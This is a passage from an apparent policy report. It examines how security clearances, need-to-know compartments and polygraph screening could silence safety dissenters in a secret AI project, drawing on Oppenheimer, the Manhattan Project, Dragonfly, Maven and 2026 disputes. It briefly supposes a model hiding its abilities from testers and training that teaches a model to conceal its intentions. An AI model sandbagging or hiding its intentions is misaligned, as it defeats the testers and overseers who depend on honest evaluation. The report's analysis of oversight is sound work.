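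The AEC's letter of charges against Oppenheimer contained 24 allegations. All but the last concerned his associations and his honesty about them. He had given money to communist causes, and his wife, his brother and a former fiancée had belonged to the Communist Party or been close to it. He had also given security officers conflicting accounts of a conversation in which his friend Haakon Chevalier told him about a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. The last allegation was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, continued to oppose it after Truman decided to pursue it, and helped persuade other scientists not to work on it.

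A three-member board chosen by the AEC heard the case in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer had a clearance and could use classified documents, while Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and sometimes had to leave the room. The FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. One of the majority's reasons was his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, which it found disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role.

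The commissioners then voted four to one against him on different grounds. The majority wrote that they had not relied on his advice about the bomb, and cited defects of character and his associations. They voted on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, so the ruling did little to protect secrets beyond what the contract's expiry would have done.

Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers about Chevalier, and an adjudicator today could refuse a clearance over a lie like that. But the AEC already knew about Chevalier and most of Oppenheimer's other associations when it cleared him in 1947, before he gave his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Most plausibly, the old associations gave officials a permissible reason to remove an adviser whose influence they wanted to end. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, but it did not change the result.

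In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. Her department had inherited the AEC's weapons work. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that the process had been biased, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

The Energy Department, which might host a government AI project, now uses the 13 SEAD-4 guidelines to decide who gets access (Federal Register, 2017). None of these guidelines would support the charge about the hydrogen bomb, but adjudicators could still use the other charges against someone who was really being punished for their advice.

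### Rules against retaliation

Before 2012, an employee who lost a clearance in retaliation for whistleblowing had no real remedy, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD's Two-Track System for Resolving Whistleblower Reprisal and Why It Isn't Working* (2018). President Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive 19* (2012) forbids agencies to use clearances for reprisal and has the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, review complaints. Congress put similar protection into law in 2014, at 50 U.S.C. 3341(j). ODNI's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016) extends the ban to decisions about the intelligence agencies' contractors, who could one day include an AI developer's staff.

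An employee who believes a revocation was retaliation can complain to the inspector general and then ask for review by an outside panel. But the panel can only recommend that the agency head take corrective action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (2014). A later directive, SEAD-9, lets current and former employees appeal the agency's final decision to the director of national intelligence, according to ClearanceJobs' *SEAD 9 Establishes Policy to Help Protect Whistleblower Security Clearances*.

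The statute protects people who tell specified officials about a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not protect disclosures to journalists. A researcher who reports that a model has helped a tester design a pathogen would probably qualify. A researcher who thinks a legal training run may produce an uncontrollable system might struggle to show that the danger was specific.

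Even when an employee has made a protected report, the statute lets the agency defend revoking their clearance by showing that it would have done so anyway, and reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the threat. The law also bars appeals of suspensions for investigation that last no more than a year, or longer if the agency head certifies a need. *Egan* left Congress free to let courts overrule the agencies, but Congress specified that nothing in the 2014 law permits judicial review.

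Agencies have been slow to apply even these rules. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the Justice Department's policy on retaliatory clearance decisions was inconsistent with the statute. The department revised the policy in July 2024, but GAO concluded that complainants could still go without a remedy even after the department's inspector general had found retaliation.

No agency appears to publish a success rate for clearance complaints. The closest available figure comes from an unpublished inspector general's review that the Daily Beast described in 2018. It covered 190 retaliation complaints of all kinds at six intelligence agencies, which had upheld only one, after 742 days. Some of the other 189 were surely weak, and the review predates SEAD-9. Even so, that record would give little reassurance to a researcher deciding whether to report a danger.

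### The revocations of 2025

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. On 25 February he suspended the clearances of people at the law firm Covington & Burling who had helped the prosecutor Jack Smith, and on 6 March he issued an order against another firm, Perkins Coie, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted in a later case. Similar orders against other firms soon followed.

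A March memorandum revoked the clearances of people including Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden, according to the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers from the intelligence agencies and the military for more than thirty years. In August the director of national intelligence, whose office hears SEAD-9 appeals, announced the revocation of clearances for another 37 current and former officials.

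The closest case to an AI developer's situation is an April 2025 order that revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had publicly contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order also directed agencies to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. He resigned from SentinelOne within days. An AI developer whose researchers all needed clearances would have far more to lose from such an order than SentinelOne did, so it would have a strong reason to part with an outspoken employee before an order was issued.

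Zaid sued in May 2025, and on 23 December Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from applying the memorandum to him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali accepted that courts may not second-guess predictions about security risk, but held that they may examine how the government revoked a clearance. Zaid had received no individual review. Ali thought Zaid was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against him for his choice of clients. He also thought Zaid was likely to prove a denial of due process, because the government had publicly branded him disloyal and cut him off from his profession. The revocation also interfered with his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice, which matters to any whistleblower whose evidence is secret.

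The government obeyed the injunction but left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*. If agencies gave Zaid an ordinary review and found fault with his conduct, he would have a much weaker case. Ali's reasoning protects people from revocation without a process, so a careful official can avoid that obstacle by providing one.

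The government appealed in Zaid's case and against four rulings that had struck down the law-firm orders. At the D.C. Circuit hearing on those orders on 14 May 2026, Justice Department lawyer Abhishek Kambli argued that courts could not review the president's clearance decisions even if they targeted all Catholics or all Jews, as Curriden (2026) reported in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026) reports that he argued the same about a person who loses a clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe.

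Kambli relied on *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision in which the same court refused to review a clearance dispute. Paul Clement, representing the firms, answered that *Lee* concerned an individual case, whereas the president had suspended clearances for whole firms without considering anyone individually. He also pointed out that Trump withdrew an order against another firm, Paul Weiss, a week after issuing it, once the firm promised free legal work worth tens of millions of dollars.

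The judges seemed unsympathetic to most of the government's case. But a lawyer who spoke to the press after the hearing thought the clearance provisions were among the government's best chances of a partial win, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. Judge Neomi Rao doubted that precedent allowed the court to resolve that part of the dispute. The Clearinghouse still listed Zaid's case as ongoing when it updated the docket in July 2026.

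In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Virginia held in July 2026 that the CIA and ODNI must let dismissed intelligence officers appeal their terminations, as Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reported. The government asked the full court to reconsider. The case concerned jobs rather than clearances, but the ruling fits Ali's distinction between procedure and judgement. It too was about whether officials must offer an appeal, which judges find easier to decide than who is a security risk.

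### When the employer is the judge

Under the SL5 draft's private Sensitivity Levels, the company would decide who gets access. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* calls for a fresh check whenever continuous monitoring produces a "triggering event". So if a researcher disputed a safety test that a product launch depended on, the company launching the product would decide whether that researcher could still be trusted with the model.

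The security chief might be scrupulous, but would still answer to executives who want the launch. An adjudicator at a defence agency usually has no stake in a contractor's product, but a government can have just as great a conflict of interest over its own project. In the 1954 Oppenheimer case, the Atomic Energy Commission employed him as an adviser, brought the charges against him, chose the board that heard them and made the final decision on his clearance.

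The private path has one legal advantage for staff. *Egan* protects the executive branch's judgement, so a company could not rely on it in the same way to stop a court from examining why it withdrew an employee's access. The employee could bring an ordinary claim for discrimination or, where state law allows, for retaliation. But the federal ban on retaliatory clearance decisions covers only government clearances, not a company's private tiers. Losing SenL-5 at one company would not automatically bar anyone from another, unless the companies began to share their findings.

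Neither private vetting nor a government clearance is clearly better for a dissenter. A contractor's employee with a government clearance can often get a hearing before an administrative judge, but courts review the outcome very little. An employee in a private tier might get no hearing but be able to bring a lawsuit that a court could decide. A company could improve its own process by sending contested cases to someone outside its management.

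### Foreign staff and the case for graduated vetting

Many AI researchers in the United States could not get a clearance because, as LawAI notes, only citizens are eligible. A project that required clearances for all core researchers would exclude noncitizens regardless of their conduct. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly imposed a similar restriction through export controls, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

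On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to it and the related Mythos 5. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order expressly covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The government cited national security and a disputed flaw that might let users bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign staff. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models.

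Nobody has shown that the letter was aimed at dissent, but it would have had a considerable effect on dissent if it had lasted. A foreign safety researcher at Anthropic could no longer test the models for dangerous behaviour and had no individual review through which to regain access. Foreign employees may also be more cautious about objecting if their right to stay in the country depends on their job.

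Supporters of graduated vetting have a good answer to this sort of exclusion. A proposal in Just Security would have developers adopt technology control plans, which defence and semiconductor firms use to set out who may use controlled technology and on what conditions. Checks on most employees would cover only immigration status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests for cyber and weapons capabilities would face a review of travel, contacts and financial ties to certain countries. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would need something like a full clearance, with continuous vetting against criteria based on SEAD-4.

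A company that can show it has carefully examined its riskiest roles has a better argument against a ban on all its foreign staff. Some arms-export rules already take a similar approach, letting companies clear foreign employees based on their actual contacts instead of nationality alone. If close vetting is limited to the most sensitive roles, engineers in other roles could also speak up or change jobs without attracting an adjudicator's attention.

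The arrangement protects some safety staff less well. People who test whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would be in the more heavily vetted group, because their tests can produce the information the controls are meant to protect. They are also among the people most likely to find a reason to delay a release. Chinese nationals would face a further barrier, because the government's policy under the stricter arms-export rules is to deny them licences. The Just Security article acknowledges that companies may have to exclude these employees from some weapons tests, while keeping them on other work with the same models.

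## Compartmentalization: fewer people who know enough to object

An employee who passes every check may still see very little of a project. In a secret programme, people need both a clearance and a job-related reason, called a need-to-know, to see a given piece of information. Concern about safety does not normally count as such a reason. Managers divide the project into compartments, keep a list of who may enter each one, and forbid people on a list to discuss the work with anyone who is not on it. The head of a project often has a say in who gets access, and so in who will know enough to criticise it.

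Compartments limit dissent in three ways. First, fewer people see the whole risk. An engineer who speeds up training, for example, may never hear that testers caught the model hiding its abilities. Second, someone who does see the risk cannot ask a colleague outside the compartment whether the worry makes sense. Third, people who separately reach the same conclusion do not find out about each other, so they cannot organise a petition or a joint refusal.

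### Dragonfly before and after the leak

All of this can happen in a company with no state secrets. Google's Dragonfly project was a search engine for China that would censor subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which drew on four people who had worked on Dragonfly, reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about it. Executives kept the project's teams apart, even on technical questions, and often took no notes at high-level meetings. They told some team members that they could lose their jobs for discussing the project with outsiders.

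Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google, reviewed Dragonfly's effect on privacy. His team warned in a report that Google would have to operate as part of the Chinese government's policing and surveillance system. He planned to present the report to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. When it took place in June 2017, nobody told Zunger or the security team. He thought executives had excluded them deliberately, and that the limits on discussion seemed intended "to prevent internal objections". Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions.

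Dragonfly stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept exposed it in August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed a letter of protest, more than had ever officially known about the project. In the letter, which Gizmodo reproduced in *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership*, they wrote that most of them had learned of the project from the news. They asked for an ethics review that included ordinary employees, and for enough openness to let staff choose what they worked on.

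That December, members of the privacy team complained that Dragonfly's engineers had kept a data analysis system secret from them. Google shut the system down, which "effectively ended" the project, as Gallagher (2018) reported in *Google reportedly halts Chinese data collection program*. By then senators, the vice president and human rights groups had criticized Dragonfly, so the privacy team was no longer objecting alone. Before the leak, management had dismissed many of the same concerns when people inside the project raised them.

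### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose departure from OpenAI set off the dispute over its exit agreements, expects something similar with much higher stakes. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will hide it for months because it fears a public backlash, competitors racing harder and being shut down. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. Because the AI would do much of the research itself, the project would need fewer people than Dragonfly did.

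He argues that only a few dozen of those people would be responsible for making the newest systems safe and judging whether they were. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House would bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak.

Kokotajlo thinks the company would brief the White House to protect itself against whistleblowers. If the president knew nothing about the project, a whistleblower's story might alarm him enough to close it. But if the company had already told him that the technology was dangerous and had to be kept out of Chinese hands, his first thought about a whistleblower would be "Traitor!" Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system run by people who wrongly believe they can trust it.

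The estimate of a few dozen is reasonable for safety teams, and close to Aschenbrenner's guess at how many people need to know the details of a breakthrough. But a company would have more trouble hiding a model's capabilities from its researchers, because the model speeds up research only if they use it. The company could more easily hide a bad test result.

Small groups already make the final decisions. Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer who testified before the Senate, recalls that the company's framework for dangerous capabilities made the chief executive the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to deploy. A safety group would advise him, but its advice would not be binding. Compartments would mostly reduce the number of other people who knew about a decision and could object to it.

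Kokotajlo's prediction about the president is the least certain part. A president told by a company that its system is safe may be furious to learn that executives hid a failed test, and may welcome the person who revealed it. A president who knew about the danger and accepted it is more likely to react with "Traitor!", because the disclosure would embarrass him too. Kokotajlo adds that probably no other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval. Congress can refuse to fund a government project, but it has less leverage over a company spending its own money.

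Officials have treated disagreement as a security problem before. In 2026, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Because that dispute was with a company, it is weaker evidence of how a president would treat an individual engineer.

Kokotajlo is not confident in the argument. He used to think openness would make the race worse, but changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race anyway and China's government to find out. He therefore wants companies to publish much more about their systems' abilities and safety, though not the weights.

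### Thirty people or five hundred

A made-up example gives a rough idea of how much the number of people who know about a danger might matter. Assume that n people know and that each has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is (0.98)^n, so the chance of at least one objection is 1 − (0.98)^n.

| People who know | Chance of at least one objection | Chance of at least two |
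|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 12% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last column matters because a second objector can check the first one's reasoning and make it harder for managers to treat the problem as one person's grievance.

Members of a compartment do not decide independently, because they share a manager, hear the same briefings and have passed the same vetting. Suppose that half the time a reassuring briefing silences everyone, and that otherwise each person has a 4 per cent chance of objecting. Each person's average chance of objecting is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one objection falls to about 35 per cent for 30 people and 50 per cent for 500. Adding people therefore helps much less if they all hear the same briefings. But people in a small group may feel more personally responsible. If each of the 30 independently had a 7.4 per cent chance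 of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 90 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to mistaken objections. If 500 people each have a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe system, leaders will almost certainly hear at least one. They can't stop for every objection, so somebody has to examine the reasons behind each one.

A single objection may also achieve nothing, even when it comes from a powerful person. Ralph Bard was under secretary of the US Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. He dissented from its recommendation to use the bomb without warning, resigned, and got a meeting with President Truman, where he argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the question of invasion carefully, as Gest recounts in *The July 1945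 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. The plan did not change, even though Bard had more information and better access than almost anyone else who objected.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project divided its work among several secret sites and restricted talk between them. Scientists still discussed the consequences of building the bomb, especially at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 2 June 1945, Arthur Compton, a member of a scientific panel advising the Interim Committee, briefed the laboratory's staff on the committee's findings. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the briefing set off "a flurry of activity".

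Nine days later, seven scientists led by the Nobel laureate James Franck completed a secret report, *The Franck Report* (1945). The scientists described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and set off an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Military censors later inked out one sentence and rewrote another, in which the scientists had asked that the decision not be left "to military tacticians alone".

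Compton's panel, which also included Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, told the Interim Committee that scientists disagreed about how to use the bomb. But the four saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". So the dissenters' view reached policymakers, though only in a summary by people who rejected it.

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, decided to petition the president. By his own account, he realised that a test must be close when the authorities suddenly tightened security by banning telephone calls to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

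In his first draft, dated 3 July, Leo Szilard asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. The draft attracted 59 signatures in Chicago, according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), and Szilard then rewrote it to gain wider support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the signatories asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them.

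An annotated transcript of Szilard's petition lists 70 signatories in Chicago, among them the physicist Eugene Wigner, an assistant director, several biologists and many junior chemists and research assistants. Gest, who signed a related petition at Oak Ridge, counted 67 signatories in Chicago, at least 67 at Oak Ridge and about 152 across three petitions. According to a note to *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard had sent copies of his first version to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it.

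Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the final petition through official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves's office delivered it to the office of Secretary of War Henry Stimson on 1 August, thirteen days after Compton received it and five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put it in a secret file. By contrast, Groves had told project staff to skip all channels and telephone him if they thought anything would delay the bomb by even a day.

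In a 1946 memorandum, Captain Gordon Arneson, a War Department officer, recorded the reasons for keeping the petition from Truman. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel, and that the president was abroad. But Nichols had recommended sending the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", partly to keep the scientists' activities in "proper channels".

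Nichols's comments show how dissent can be obscured as it is reported up a hierarchy. He cited a poll of Chicago scientists as evidence that they broadly supported the existing plans, and later summarised it as 61 per cent in favour of military use against Japan. But 46 of those 61 points came from people who wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. A magazine later counted the same 46 points as support for a demonstration, and reported that 72 per cent had favoured one.

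While the petition was circulating, Groves also wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking material against Szilard, according to the introduction to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Officials later drew up lists that marked the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the transcript of the petition, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove that anyone lost a job for signing.

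The petition might not have changed the outcome even if it had not been blocked. Gest himself thought that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for anyone to reverse it. Compartments were also only one reason dissent gathered in Chicago. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the laboratory had largely finished its main task, so its scientists had more time to think than those still building the bomb. The Chicago scientists mostly objected from within, unlike the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb.

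The project handled one technical fear much better. Some physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Saunders and Kokotajlo both recount that scientists inside the project did calculations and concluded before the test that it was safe. In this case, secrecy did not exclude the people best able to check the answer, and they had sound physical theory to work with.

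Saunders doubts that AI researchers will have theory that good. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". If they are right, agreement among thirty insiders would be weaker evidence of safety than it was in 1945, and cutting those insiders off from outside critics would do more harm.

### Maven and the letters of 2026

Google's best-known staff revolt succeeded because so many employees knew about the project they opposed. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and a dozen engineers resigned, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Workers Openly Ask Bosses To Cancel The Company's Secret, Censored Search*. Google promised not to renew the contract.

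Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, says the company then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she told Fortune (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused because they did not rule out domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse as well. The letter accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that its rival would agree first, and said this tactic could succeed only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

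The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously, so employees could see how many others agreed without exposing themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that the count grew from about 200 to nearly 900. The letter was possible because Anthropic's dispute was public and staff at both companies knew roughly what the Pentagon wanted.

A second letter followed in April, after Google's negotiations over classified work became known. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all such work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). In a passage quoted by The Next Web, they argued that harmful uses could occur on isolated military networks "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

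Google signed the deal anyway. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names, but a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues still had not heard of the contract and some did not know about the letter. About 0.5 per cent of the parent company's workforce signed the 2026 letter, whereas roughly 4.5 per cent of Google's then much smaller workforce had signed the Maven petition.

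Poor internal communication explains only part of that fall. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, several competitors had accepted similar terms, and Google's leaders now wanted military business. Well-informed people with good access also failed to stop the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying from inside. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes appeals to senior figures before Google quietly signed. OpenAI's agreement attracted more attention, including a customer boycott. Its chief executive apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

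More DeepMind staff left in October, including the engineer Sofia Liguori, whose resignation Biddle (2026) covered in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Another, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to have little idea how the Pentagon was using its models, according to a Chinese report by 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). Google answered that it reviews such contracts consistently and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. But if Kirsch is right, an employee who asks a manager about a worrying classified use could find that the manager doesn't know about it either.

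### Letting safety staff see across compartments

Supporters of compartments can reply that a project could restrict most employees to their own part of the work and still give a safety team access to all of it. OpenAI wanted something like this in its Pentagon negotiations. It asked that researchers with security clearances be able to track how the military used its models and advise on risks. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) predicted that officials might resist this as too much private influence over government work.

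Giving a safety team access to every compartment would let someone see the whole risk, but it would also weaken security. If a project has ten compartments of 30 people each, with nobody in more than one, a spy who recruits one employee learns at most a tenth of the secrets. Adding a safety team of 12 with access to everything raises the number of people who could betray any particular secret from 30 to 42, and the number who could betray all of them from zero to 12. A foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 12. RAND's strictest level for protecting algorithmic secrets forbids anyone from belonging to two top compartments for much the same reason, so the safety team would need an exemption.

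Managers could reduce the risk by showing reviewers test results and letting them question the model, while withholding most of the training methods. That should be enough to tell whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it may not show whether training has taught the model to hide its intentions, because reviewers might need to know exactly what the developers rewarded. They could read those details in a secure room without taking copies, but they would still remember the ideas.

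Saunders accepts that some secrecy is legitimate, but argues that the risk of a leak should not be "a trump card applicable in every circumstance". He wants anyone who invokes that risk to point to a specific threat, based on current intelligence. For a safety team, that would mean explaining why a particular reviewer must not see a particular file, instead of excluding the whole team by default.

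Twelve people are also very few. If each has the 2 per cent chance of objecting from the earlier example, the probability that at least one objects is only about 22 per cent. Safety reviewers should be more willing to object than most employees, since their job is to find problems. If each had a 10 per cent chance of objecting, the probability would rise to 72 per cent. They would also need access that the head of the project could not take away. Zunger's team had a formal right to review Dragonfly, but Google's leaders still held the meeting about it without them.

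## Polygraphs and leak investigations

Compartments limit who learns a secret, and agencies use polygraphs to find out whether those people have told anyone else. Hardly any published work on AI security explicitly recommends polygraphs. The SL5 draft leaves them out, and Aschenbrenner called for integrity tests without explaining what they would involve. But the agencies most likely to guard or host a government AI project already rely on them. Staff at US intelligence agencies routinely take one every few years to keep a clearance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

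### How an examination runs

A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and usually sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner has to infer lies from these physical reactions, and an honest person who is afraid of failing can react the same way as a liar.

In a typical screening, the examiner interviews the employee and goes over the questions, then attaches the sensors and asks each one several times. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, gives "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" as an example of a question. In a common format, the examiner compares the reaction to that question with the reaction to a vaguer one about past dishonesty, which should trouble an honest person more. If the security question produces the stronger reaction, the examiner asks the employee to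 explain it.

A counterintelligence examination covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unreported foreign contacts, misuse of government computers and unauthorised disclosure of classified information. Under *ICPG 704.6*, 2015 guidance for the intelligence agencies, an expanded examination, which some agencies call "full scope", adds crime, drugs and false answers on security forms. The expanded examination intrudes further into private life, but both cover unauthorised disclosure, the topic most dangerous to a dissenter. That topic expressly includes disclosures to the media, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks*. Agencies can also examine someone about a single issue, such as one leak.

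An employee who had secretly given a reporter evidence of a failed safety test would have to confess, lie or refuse the polygraph. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.91* (2010), people who refuse a polygraph or cannot complete one successfully may lose access to classified information.

Someone who has broken no rule may also dread being asked about unauthorized disclosures. Suppose a researcher has reported a dangerous model to an inspector general who was entitled to hear it. The researcher can truthfully deny making an unauthorized disclosure but may not be sure that every detail was authorized, and that worry alone could look like deception. If the examiner then asks about the reaction, the researcher must either leave it unexplained or reveal a confidential complaint to the agency. The National Research Council also found evidence that truthful people may react the way examiners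 expect liars to if others believe they are guilty. A known critic whom managers already suspect of leaking could therefore be more likely to fail the test.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, which it considered poor in quality. Most were staged experiments in which some volunteers committed a mock crime and lied about it. The council concluded that tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested have not learned how to beat them. Screening is almost certainly less accurate, because the questions are vague and nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

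The council used a hypothetical example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 per cent of the time. That is better than the council thought real screening could achieve. The agency would still have to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing.

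| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Set to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

The problem is mainly that spies are rare. At the stricter threshold, the test wrongly fails only 16 per cent of innocent people, but that is about 1,600 of the 9,990. At the same rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff and one spy could expect about 160 innocent people to fail, and it might be unable to replace some of them.

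At the more lenient threshold, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that many security officials believed anyone who passes is cleared. It advised agencies to use a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment.

In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, both long-standing critics of polygraphs, reviewed newer research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the council's main findings still stood. *Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) cites an estimate that false positives and false negatives may each occur in as many as 25 per cent of cases. At that rate, the council's hypothetical agency would miss two or three spies and fail about 2,500 innocent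 people.

### What the 1988 Act allows

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bans private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff (Department of Labor, *Fact Sheet #36*, 2008). An AI developer that adopted private sensitivity tiers could not add routine polygraphs to them.

The Act does let a private employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, request a polygraph from an employee who had access and whom it reasonably suspects. The employee may refuse, and the company needs other evidence before it can fire anyone over a refusal or a failed test. The theft of model weights would easily fit this exemption. A safety memo leaked to a newspaper would fit less well, because the company would have to show that the leak had harmed its business.

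The national security exemption applies only to tests run by the federal government. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the government may test a Defense Department contractor's employees for counterintelligence purposes, but the contractor may not run the tests itself. Other clauses cover contractors of the intelligence agencies and the FBI. The Energy Department clause covers only atomic energy defence, so a general AI project at one of the department's laboratories might fall outside it.

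A developer that took on classified Pentagon work therefore still could not screen its own staff by polygraph, but government examiners could. Read literally, the Pentagon clause covers any employee of a contractor, including people who do not work on the contract. It may already apply to AI developers with Pentagon contracts. But the clause only lifts a ban, so the tests would be compulsory only if some other rule or contract term required them. An examiner who asked whether staff had criticised the chief executive would also struggle to justify the question as counterintelligence.

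### The weapons laboratories

In 1999 officials suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of passing nuclear secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. In the meantime, Congress ordered polygraphs for people in sensitive jobs at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories.

Many of the scientists objected. A commission on laboratory security led by John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, reported in 2002 that polygraphs had caused "severe morale problems" and that staff did not accept them. According to the National Research Council, the Hamre Commission warned that using them as a simplistic screen would "undermine morale and eventually undermine the very goal of good security". The commission wanted to screen only people with access to the most sensitive secrets. In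 2003, the council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for the department to rely on for employee screening.

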